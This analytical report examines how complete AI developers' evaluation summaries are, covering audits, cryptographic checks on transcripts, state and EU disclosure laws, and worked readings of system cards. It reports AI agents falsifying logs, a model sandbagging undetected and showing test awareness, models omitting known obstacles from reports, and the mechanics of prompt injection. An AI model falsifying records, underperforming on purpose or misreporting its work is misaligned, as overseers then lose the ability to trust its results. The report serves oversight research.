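The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. METR's review of the February report meets several of these requirements. It lists the private documents METR received, and a footnote says the findings don't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The requirements don't explicitly cover who could block publication, which would be worth adding under integrity.

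Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimum and 2 for full reporting. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Seventeen of the 20 gave no information on integrity, and none scored 2. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so an honest and independent evaluator could still have scored zero. Some newer reports, including METR's, are more open, but readers of most of these older ones had to trust that the evaluator was independent.

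Readers also need to know how much an audit could have uncovered. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out material deception by the company.

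Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. By their standard, no reviewer today can promise that a developer has not deceived it about something important. METR's spring review, which depended on documents from Anthropic, seems closer to level 1, while its access since October might support level 2. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold, because a company may change its models or safeguards within days.

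### How a reviewer can tell that the record is whole

A reviewer may read everything it receives and still miss evidence that the developer held back. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers received the fuller set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, according to Reuters. If they had kept to their original plan of two days at OpenAI, they would have had to base their report on the weaker first set.

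Charnock and colleagues recommend that reviewers combine direct access to a company's systems with documents and interviews, because each can reveal something the others omit. For example, a reviewer who can search the company's database doesn't have to rely on what an employee selects from it, and an engineer may mention a test that appears in none of the documents. They also want a company that refuses a request to give the reviewer a specific reason, from which the reviewer also learns that the material exists.

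Figures kept for another purpose are especially useful for checking whether transcripts are complete. Suppose the computing bill for an evaluation shows that the model processed 5 billion tokens, but the transcripts contain only 4.6 billion, so about 8% are missing. The explanation may be innocent, such as crashed runs that nobody saved, but the reviewer can ask about the gap. The check works only if both figures count tokens the same way and the people who selected the transcripts could not alter the bill.

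### What hashes and signatures can prove

Cryptography can make some kinds of tampering much easier to detect. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, usually written as 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single comma in the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its transcripts on the day a test ends and keep the transcripts secret. A reviewer who receives them a year later can compute the hash again. If it matches, the files have not changed since the developer published the hash.

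If a file is short or predictable, outsiders can guess its contents and test each guess against the hash. For example, if 16 people each chose one of four answers, there are about 4.3 billion possible sets of answers, which a computer can try quickly. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and sharing the string only with the reviewer, along with the file.

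A single hash can also cover a large collection of files. The developer hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. For 100,000 transcripts, this takes 17 rounds. The developer can later prove that a particular transcript belongs to the collection by supplying that transcript and 17 other hashes, without revealing any other transcript. If the developer publishes the final hash and the number of transcripts before a public lottery selects a random sample to show, the developer can't swap an embarrassing transcript for a better one or redraw the sample.

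A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a file. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Logging software can sign each entry as it writes it and include the hash of the previous entry, so that removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain of hashes. A developer that holds the secret key could still rebuild the chain and sign everything again, or cut entries off the end. To guard against both, an outsider needs to receive the latest hash regularly, perhaps every hour, and keep it where the developer can't change it.

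None of these methods can show that a record was complete or true to begin with. If a developer deletes 40 bad runs and then hashes the remaining 99,960, every check will succeed. The developer could also run the evaluation ten times, publish ten hashes under different names and later reveal only the best set. A signature on a false log proves only that the holder of the key signed it. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their logs, and a hash made afterward would have matched the false version. The logging software therefore has to run where the model being tested can't reach it.

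To detect missing runs, someone other than the developer has to know how many there should be. An outside reviewer could issue a numbered permit before each run, and the developer would then have to account for every permit, including those for runs that crashed. This would not reveal runs the developer made secretly on other computers, although a large evaluation would probably leave traces in the developer's computing bills.

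Anthropic could have published a hash of the 16 original survey answers before it contacted the five employees. METR could then have confirmed that it was seeing the original answers, instead of relying on Anthropic's account. But the hash would not have revealed that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. To find that mistake, someone still had to read the answers and compare them with the published sentence.

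## What the law requires published summaries to say

Anthropic chose to let METR read its survey results. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now written rules on what large AI developers must publish. The rules are fairly precise about who must publish and when, but much vaguer about what a summary must contain. The European rules have the most detailed list of contents, but it applies to a report that goes to a regulator and that the public may never see.

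### Which rules are in force

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It gives no starting date for its rules on summaries, so they took effect on January 1, 2026, under the general rule described in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. California's was therefore the only one of these three state laws in force in December 2026.

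The EU's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or by showing in another way that they meet the rules. Meta had declined to sign the code as of January 2026, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

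The state laws cover a narrow range of dangers. California and Illinois require developers to summarize their risk assessments only if they have annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The assessments concern "catastrophic" risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. These laws don't require summaries to include how often an agent deletes customers' files, which an insurer might want to know.

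### What the public gets

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. It must also summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took to follow its safety framework. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement.

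The act does not define "summary". The developer doesn't have to name the harness, report the number of runs or give a margin of error. It could write only that it had tested the model for biological and cyber risks and that the results were below its thresholds, and plausibly argue that this summarized its assessments and their results. The legislators found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. But they left the format to each developer and only encouraged developers to match the industry's best practices, so a developer may ignore STREAM and similar lists.

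Illinois uses almost the same wording but also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, to make it easier to verify claims about models. Software could then collect them automatically, which might save some of the work of building a database like Ghosh and colleagues'. But the act doesn't specify any fields, so a machine-readable summary could still be vague.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists similar basic facts that New York's transparency report, which can also be a system card, must include. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act. Those rules could presumably specify in more detail what a summary must contain. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar general power to make rules.

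The European code requires a developer to publish a summarized version of its safety report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, which are roughly large-scale risks from the most capable models. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The developer doesn't have to publish one if the model qualifies as at least as safe as an accepted reference model.

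### What the regulator gets

The full version of that safety report, called a Model Report, is far more demanding. The developer must give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time the model goes on the market. It may not redact anything unless national security law requires it to. (The AI Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.)

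The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The developer must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compare scores across versions of the model, across test settings and, where applicable, with human scores. It must also state what access and resources the evaluators had, why it considers the risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

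Of the four texts, the code therefore comes closest to a standard of completeness, but it leaves important gaps. Its list of contents doesn't mention crashed or discarded runs, and its glossary gives sample size and agreement between graders only as examples of how a developer might show that a test is sound. The developer also makes the first judgment about which results are relevant, and smaller companies may give less detail.

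The code also requires the developer to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can interpret the results for itself. These samples may be whole transcripts. The developer must add any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and must provide a larger random sample if the office asks for one.

The right to ask for more transcripts is probably more useful than the five themselves, because five will seldom include any rare behavior. The provision also doesn't specify who draws the sample or how, so the AI Office would need to check that the developer had not redrawn it.

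A developer must also revise its Model Report when it learns of something that seriously undermines its case for accepting the risks, such as a major incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. It must send updates for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Each update includes a changelog explaining what changed and why.

State regulators receive much less. Large developers in California send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public can't get these summaries through a records request. Illinois has a similar arrangement with its emergency management agency. So even the officials responsible for oversight rely on a summary, and neither law lists what it must contain.

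### Redactions and retention

In California and Illinois, a developer may redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York has very similar rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The required description resembles a very short Vaughn index. The developer does not have to state whether the missing information bears on its conclusions, which is what a reader would most want to know.

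The European code also lets developers remove sensitive material from the public version, but the measure that allows this doesn't require them to mark or explain the gaps. Readers may therefore be unable to tell that anything is missing, even though the AI Office has the full text.

The five-year record-keeping rule applies only to information that a developer redacted from a document. If the developer never put its transcripts in the document, this rule doesn't require it to explain their absence or keep them. The European rule requires developers to keep a detailed description of the evaluations, including their results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. But a description can't settle a dispute about what a model did in a particular run. A developer could follow these rules and still have deleted the logs by the time someone questions a 2026 evaluation in 2030.

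### When a summary misleads

California's SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A developer has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Illinois has the same ban and defense.

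A ban on misleading statements probably covers some omissions, because leaving something out can create a false impression. But it does little about a summary that only lacks detail. If a developer reports that its model passed and gives no numbers, the attorney general would have to show that this misled people about a catastrophic risk. An honest mistake, such as counting one unclear survey reply as a "no", would probably fall within the good-faith defense.

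The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states forbid all frontier developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the penalties apply only to large developers. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a customer who relied on a bad summary would have to seek compensation under other laws. IRMI reports that New York also leaves enforcement to its attorney general. In Europe, the Commission's enforcement powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute.

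An attorney general also has to find out that a summary leaves something out. Employees who assess risks are the most likely to know, and California and Illinois protect them if they report their employer with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### The Illinois audit

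As of July 2026, Illinois was also the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's main section. That section bans misleading statements and requires developers to publish summaries, so an auditor would apparently have to consider whether the summaries mislead. This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to having someone compare the published account with the evidence.

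The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

The Illinois General Assembly was more specific about the audit report than about the developer's own summaries. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kind of information they reviewed. Staufer and colleagues want some of the same context in every audit report.

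Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The state also gets the redacted copy. Readers can compare the summary with the redacted report, so the summary works partly as a reading aid. The act sets no criteria for the summary and doesn't require the auditor to approve it, whereas an accountant certifying summary accounts under ISA 810 would approve them.

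An auditor can only check compliance with the rules that exist. If a vague summary satisfies the act, the auditor can correctly report that the developer complied, but readers still won't know how many runs the developer discarded.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to comply with rules enforceable since August 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
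| What the public gets | High-level summary, only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Summaries of risk assessments, results, outsiders' role and other steps | Transparency report with basic facts; further duties for large developers | As in California, but machine-readable; also an audit summary and redacted audit report |
| What the regulator gets | Full Model Report with random samples | Summaries of risks from internal use | Developers' safety reports | Summaries of risks from internal use; redacted audit report |
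| Explaining redactions | Not required in the public summary | Required where possible | Required where possible | Required where possible |
| What developers must keep | Detailed description of evaluations, 10 years | Redacted information, 5 years | Redacted information, 5 years | Redacted information, 5 years; full audit report, 5 years beyond the model's deployment |
| Enforcement | Information requests, access to models, recalls | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; no private lawsuits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

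### A prescribed form in practice

One European rule does prescribe a form, but for summaries of training data rather than evaluations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must use a six-page template from the AI Office, which has questions about public datasets, private data, material copied from websites, users' data and synthetic data. One purpose of the summary is to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights.

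Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, studied how developers had filled in the required summary. They looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. By January 20, 2026, they had found four, from Hugging Face, a Swiss national project, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, although Microsoft had not labeled the document as the required summary. The duty to publish already applied to new models, but the Commission could not enforce it for another six months, so the large developers may have published summaries since then.

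The researchers turned the template into 242 checks. Each check was worth 1 point for a sufficient answer, half a point for a partly sufficient one and nothing otherwise, and important questions had more weight. They used the checks to score transparency, which included clarity and completeness, and usefulness, which covered how easily people could find and understand the information. The Swiss summary did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33% and 25%. The other three scored between 71% and 95%.

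A fixed form made the weaknesses easy to identify. Microsoft's document left some questions about users' data unanswered. Its response to a question about whether public data had gone into training was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". SpeakLeash lost points for referring readers to outside papers instead of describing its public data sources in the summary. Readers might not have noticed either problem in a free-form summary of the kind SB 53 allows.

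The scores need some caution. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it with the first, so the scores don't reflect two independent judgments. Blankvoort and colleagues also say they averaged the section scores to get the overall figures, but the published figures don't match those averages. For usefulness, the average is about 70% for Hugging Face and 83% for SpeakLeash, while the published scores are 86% and 71%, which reverses their order. A different weighting might explain this, but readers can't tell from the description.

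The study assessed how well developers had filled in the form, not whether their answers were true. Bria AI said it had used only licensed data, so many of the questions did not apply and it could score well with a short document. The study also found that the template left so much to free text that developers filled it in quite differently. An evaluation template would probably work better with fixed fields for details such as the number of runs, but its numbers, like the answers in this form, would need outside checks.

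### Who should hold the full record

Developers have good reasons to resist publishing everything, since transcripts and elicitation details can help attackers and reveal trade secrets. California legislators accepted part of this argument and kept incident reports and assessments of internal risks out of public records because disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Charnock and colleagues, writing about voluntary embedded assessments, add that developers may fear legal and reputational damage if outsiders discover improprieties. Such damage would hurt a company, but avoiding it is a much weaker reason to withhold information from the public.

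The usual reply is that a regulator can hold information that the public can't see. Under the European code, the AI Office receives an unredacted report, while the developer may remove sensitive details from the public one. Charnock and colleagues point out that onsite inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and drug manufacturing. Inspectors who read files at a developer's office don't need to take copies away, which reduces the risk of leaks.

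The American states have mostly not taken this route, though New York considered something closer to it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original act would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. In the final version, the new office receives developers' reports instead. SB 53 makes developers keep the information they redact but gives no agency an express right to inspect it, so officials might see it only after opening an investigation or filing a lawsuit.

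Giving regulators the record helps the public only if the regulators read it and can report what they find. A judge would compare a summary of classified evidence with the evidence itself, but the reporting measures in the European Commission's code don't require the AI Office to compare a developer's public summary with the full report. The office could publish a sentence stating whether the summary is fair, which would reveal no trade secrets.

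## How to judge whether a given summary is complete enough

Until regulators publish statements of that kind, most readers have to judge a summary for themselves, often with nothing but the document in front of them. A summary can be complete enough for one decision and useless for another, so the reader has to start from the decision:

1. Write down the decision and what it would cost to be wrong.
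2. Find the claim that the decision depends on, in the developer's exact words.
3. Trace that claim to a test result.
4. List the facts that would reverse the decision if they turned out to be otherwise.
5. Mark each fact as stated, withheld with a reason, or absent.
6. Find out whether anyone other than the author has compared the summary with the underlying record.
7. Check whether the developer has changed the model, its safeguards or the summary itself since the test.

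The reader can then reach one of four verdicts:

- Rely on the summary if it includes every fact that could reverse the decision, or if the missing ones would make no difference even at their worst, and the remaining chance of error is tolerable.
- Rely on it for a narrower claim if the evidence supports something weaker than the developer's conclusion that is still useful.
- Ask for specific items if a few facts that the developer must already have would settle the matter.
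- Do not rely on it if the claim has no result behind it, if the test measured the wrong thing, or if the answers will come too late.

### The cost of being wrong

A reader can estimate how much doubt to tolerate by dividing the cost of checking a summary by the cost of relying on a misleading one. Suppose a company could test a model itself for $20,000, and a bad choice would cost $100,000 to undo. If the test were certain to expose a bad choice, it would be worth paying for only when the chance that the summary is misleading exceeds 20%. Suppose instead that a regulator could commission a review for $1 million, and a mistake could lead to $1 billion in damage, roughly the level at which California law calls a risk catastrophic. The regulator's limit would be 0.1%, 200 times lower than the company's.

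These figures are invented, real tests miss things, and some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. But the gap between the two limits is so large that better estimates would rarely close it. The company can accept a summary that it considers probably right, while the regulator needs the chance of a serious error to be below one in a thousand and would have to know a great deal about how the developer produced the summary to conclude that it is.

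### From the claim to the facts behind it

Developers often condense their conclusions into a label, which people remember better than the evidence. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces one such label to its source: OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o's persuasive ability as "Medium" risk. OpenAI had tested text and voice separately, against thresholds it set in advance. Voice was rated low risk, and text crossed into medium only "marginally". Someone choosing a voice assistant who read only the label would have overestimated the risk.

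It can also be hard to tell which product a result applies to. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security adds that Opus 5 answers biology requests that Fable blocks, and Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests. A Fable customer can therefore learn little from a Mythos 5.2 biology score about the answers to expect.

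Few people will read a whole system card, so tracing a claim usually means searching for it. The card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, by Free Systems' count. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the biology tests used to assess its "High" threshold, those used for its "Critical" threshold, and "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results the decision rested on. The details of a test may also limit what it can support. Stephen Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict the outcomes of experiments. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and OpenAI calls it exploratory, so it should not be used to settle a question about weapons.

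A reader can list the facts that could reverse a decision by going through the ten items in a good evaluation summary and asking of each, "If the answer were the opposite, would I decide differently?" For most items, the answer is usually no. For example, a company that will use a model only with its safeguards on doesn't need to know how the model behaves without them.

If a summary omits a fact that matters, the reader can assume the least favorable plausible answer and check whether their decision would change. The omission is harmless if the decision would stay the same; otherwise, the reader knows what to ask about. The same test applies to facts that a developer withholds for a stated reason, because the reason may be good but the reader still has to decide without the fact.

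### Who has checked, and what has changed

Outsiders may test a model without checking what the developer wrote about it. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Their results may support Anthropic's conclusions, but that doesn't mean any of them compared the system card with Anthropic's logs. A reader should look for a statement that someone made this comparison, and for how much of the record they saw.

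Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it on three dates that month. It corrected the scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly, removed a chart to reduce confusion, and added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable. A copy saved on the first day lacks these changes. In June, Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after release, partly because figures in three sections named the wrong model. It helps to download a fresh copy and read the change log first.

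Safeguards can change while a model's name stays almost the same. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, which may be true, but readers can't tell that from the older card. To finish this step, readers also have to check what the developer has released since the document came out.

### Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

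Two cards from September 2026, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, show how the steps work. Both companies have since published cards for newer models, which makes the last step easier to illustrate. The first hypothetical reader is a company that writes software for biology laboratories and wants a coding assistant. The second is a regulator deciding whether a model needs tighter restrictions because it could help someone make or use a weapon.

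The table shows what the text of each passage about a single test contains, since a busy reader would start there. "Absent" means only that the reader has to look elsewhere in the card or ask.

| Fact | Opus 5.5: help with novel weapons (executive summary) | GPT-6 Astra: resistance to hidden instructions (internal tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Stated: below the threshold for novel weapons | Stated: OpenAI's most robust model so far |
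| Scores | Absent | Stated: up from 96.23% to 99.79% |
| Model used for comparison | Stated: Mythos 5.1 | Not named beside the scores |
| Number of tasks or attacks | Absent | Absent |
| Margin of error | Absent | Absent |
| Safeguards on or off in the test | Absent | Absent |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Absent | Absent |
| Safeguards that customers get | Stated: same as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Absent |
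| Part played by outsiders | Absent | Stated just after: separate tests with the security company Gray Swan |

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. It released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

The software company already uses Fable 5.1 and wants to know whether Opus 5.5 will refuse its work more often. It can rely on the summary for this, because the claim about safeguards is a fact about the product, with no score to trace. At worst, the same safeguards will behave a little differently on Opus 5.5, and the company would notice within days and could switch back. The comparison would be less useful if the company were moving from Fable 5.2, because biology blocks fell by about 40% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

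The regulator needs to rely on the claim that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2. Anthropic's reason is that the model "did not improve on several of the weaknesses we considered disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doesn't name those weaknesses in the summary, so the regulator has to turn to its card for Mythos 5.1, from three weeks earlier. The word "several" also leaves open whether Opus 5.5 improved on the others. Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its determination, but that sentence follows a passage about automating AI research and seems to refer only to that.

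The regulator also has to check what CB-2 means. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic changed the definition in the spring, from a model that could "significantly help threat actors" to one that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". He considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy and a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card. The Opus 5.5 summary follows the newer wording, so Anthropic did not answer a regulator who wants to know whether the model could give any significant help with a novel weapon.

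Anthropic does have more specific evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes the newer card's account of an exercise in which teams worked with the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report to date had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results suggest that the model helped substantially but that its help did not lead to a workable plan. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but he wants to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

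After reading the Opus 5.5 summary, the regulator asks for the weaknesses that remain and the evidence for them, the weaknesses on which the model improved, the scores with safeguards off, and the result that would have counted as CB-2. Some of these may be in the body of the card, and a European regulator could also look in the Model Report. In the meantime, the regulator can act on Anthropic's statement that the model has CB-1 capabilities, because if the statement is wrong, the only result is some unnecessary precautions.

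### GPT-6 Astra and hidden instructions

Coding assistants read files and web pages that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in that material in the hope that the model will follow it. OpenAI reports that resistance to such attacks, averaged over attempts, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The lower figure is presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI compares with Astra elsewhere in the card. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18.

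The software company currently uses Sol. It would let Astra read outside code, but its staff would approve every change and Astra would have no access to passwords or patient data. OpenAI trained Astra to resist an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and the attacks in the test also come from GPT-Red. This overlap is the fact most likely to undermine the improvement. OpenAI took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training. The passage on prompt injection mentions no such precaution for the internal tests, so Astra may do less well against unfamiliar attacks.

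In the worst plausible case, Astra is no better than Sol against those. The company would then lose nothing on this point by switching, and its staff would still review the changes. It can rely on the passage to conclude that Astra resists attacks of this kind better than Sol does, but not that 99.79% of the attacks it meets will fail.

Another result in the card may be closer to the company's own use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior. But the overview that reports this result gives neither the number of flags nor the share that people confirmed as misaligned behavior.

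The regulator instead wants to know whether an outsider could take over an Astra agent and turn it on other people's systems. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The risk of a takeover depends on what happens when attackers keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts, compared with 18 at the older rate. That is a big improvement, but software can make 330 attempts quickly. The attempts may also not be independent. If most of the failures come from one weak spot, an attacker who finds it could succeed almost every time.

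More details about this test would not help much, because an average over attempts can't show how well the model resists its most persistent attacker. OpenAI uses a more suitable measure in one of its jailbreak tests, where the model passes only if it resists every attack within a given number of attempts. The regulator could ask for a prompt injection test scored the same way, with the production safeguards on and then off. Until it has those results, it should not rely on the 99.79% for this decision.

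Both readers then need to check what has changed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, and anyone who plans to use it has to start again with its card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how readily the new models refuse high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. OpenAI also said the models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The second change matters to the software company, which wouldn't want an assistant to call a program finished without mentioning that part of it had failed.

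### Omissions that leave no trace

Readers can notice that a fact is missing only if they think to look for it. If a developer ran another test, disliked the result and never mentioned it, a reader may go through all seven steps without suspecting anything. Consistency checks, independent repetition and a right to ask questions each reduce this problem by catching different omissions.

Consistency checks compare the summary with other documents, such as the card for the previous model. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models do too well on them. Even without that note, a reader who compared the two cards would have noticed that the tests were gone and could have asked why. Some mismatches have a harmless explanation. For example, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may differ from those it published at launch because it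 may have tested later versions of them.

The change log of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview shows what these checks can and can't catch. One day after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by the outside group Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of that group's report. Anyone with both documents could have spotted the difference. Anthropic also removed a quotation it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Opus 4.6. A reader would probably have needed the transcripts to spot that mistake.

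A mismatch may also be hard to interpret. A few days before the Mythos 5.2 card came out, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore couldn't be confident in the card's claims about how Mythos 5.2 affects the pace of its research. But METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability. Readers have good reason to ask Anthropic about the mismatch, but it doesn't show that the card is wrong.

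Repeating an evaluation independently can expose an omission that no document mentions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which a model is asked to help get dangerous sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. SecureBio received the model on October 26 and reported preliminary findings on October 30. With OpenAI's biological classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, so results from those versions alone would have hidden that one layer of protection had nearly disappeared.

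SecureBio's results also support part of OpenAI's account. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability since GPT-6 Astra and no distinct jump, and Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own tests similarly. The two sets of results together are better evidence than either alone, although OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to get the best performance from the model.

SecureBio found the weakness without OpenAI's logs, but it needed versions of the model that the public can't use. Someone testing only the released product would have seen the production safeguards block every request. Repeating the evaluation also can't reveal how many runs a developer discarded or how its graders scored doubtful answers, so someone has to see the original record to check these.

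Readers who have a right to question the developer can learn facts that exist only in its files or its employees' memories. Rule 1006 gives a party in court access to the documents behind a summary for much the same reason. METR found the miscounted reply in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees through private correspondence, and comparing published documents would not have uncovered it. Most readers have no right to ask questions, though a large customer can demand one in a contract.

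Because a narrow question reveals only what the reader already suspects, it is more useful to ask the developer a broad one, such as "Which other tests of this ability did you run on this model, and what did they show?" A developer can leave a result out of a card without stating anything false, but if asked directly, it has to disclose the result, refuse to answer or lie. The reader can learn something from a refusal, and lying to a customer or regulator may have legal consequences.

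Suppose 10% of summaries like this one omit a fact that would reverse the decision, and an independent check would catch 70% of those omissions. If one check finds nothing, the chance of such an omission falls to about 3%. If three equally good checks find nothing, it falls to about 0.3%. The software company would be within its 20% limit without any checks. The regulator would still be at three times its limit after all three, even if the checks don't tend to miss the same omissions.

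### Why no list is ever finished

Even a developer that answers every question honestly can't guarantee that a summary is complete. However long the list of required items, someone can describe one more fact that would overturn the conclusion. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to. It also found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor did. If a model hid its abilities during a weapons test, a developer could report every setting, run and score correctly and still mislead readers. A checklist written before models could do this would probably not have covered it, and today's lists presumably have similar gaps.

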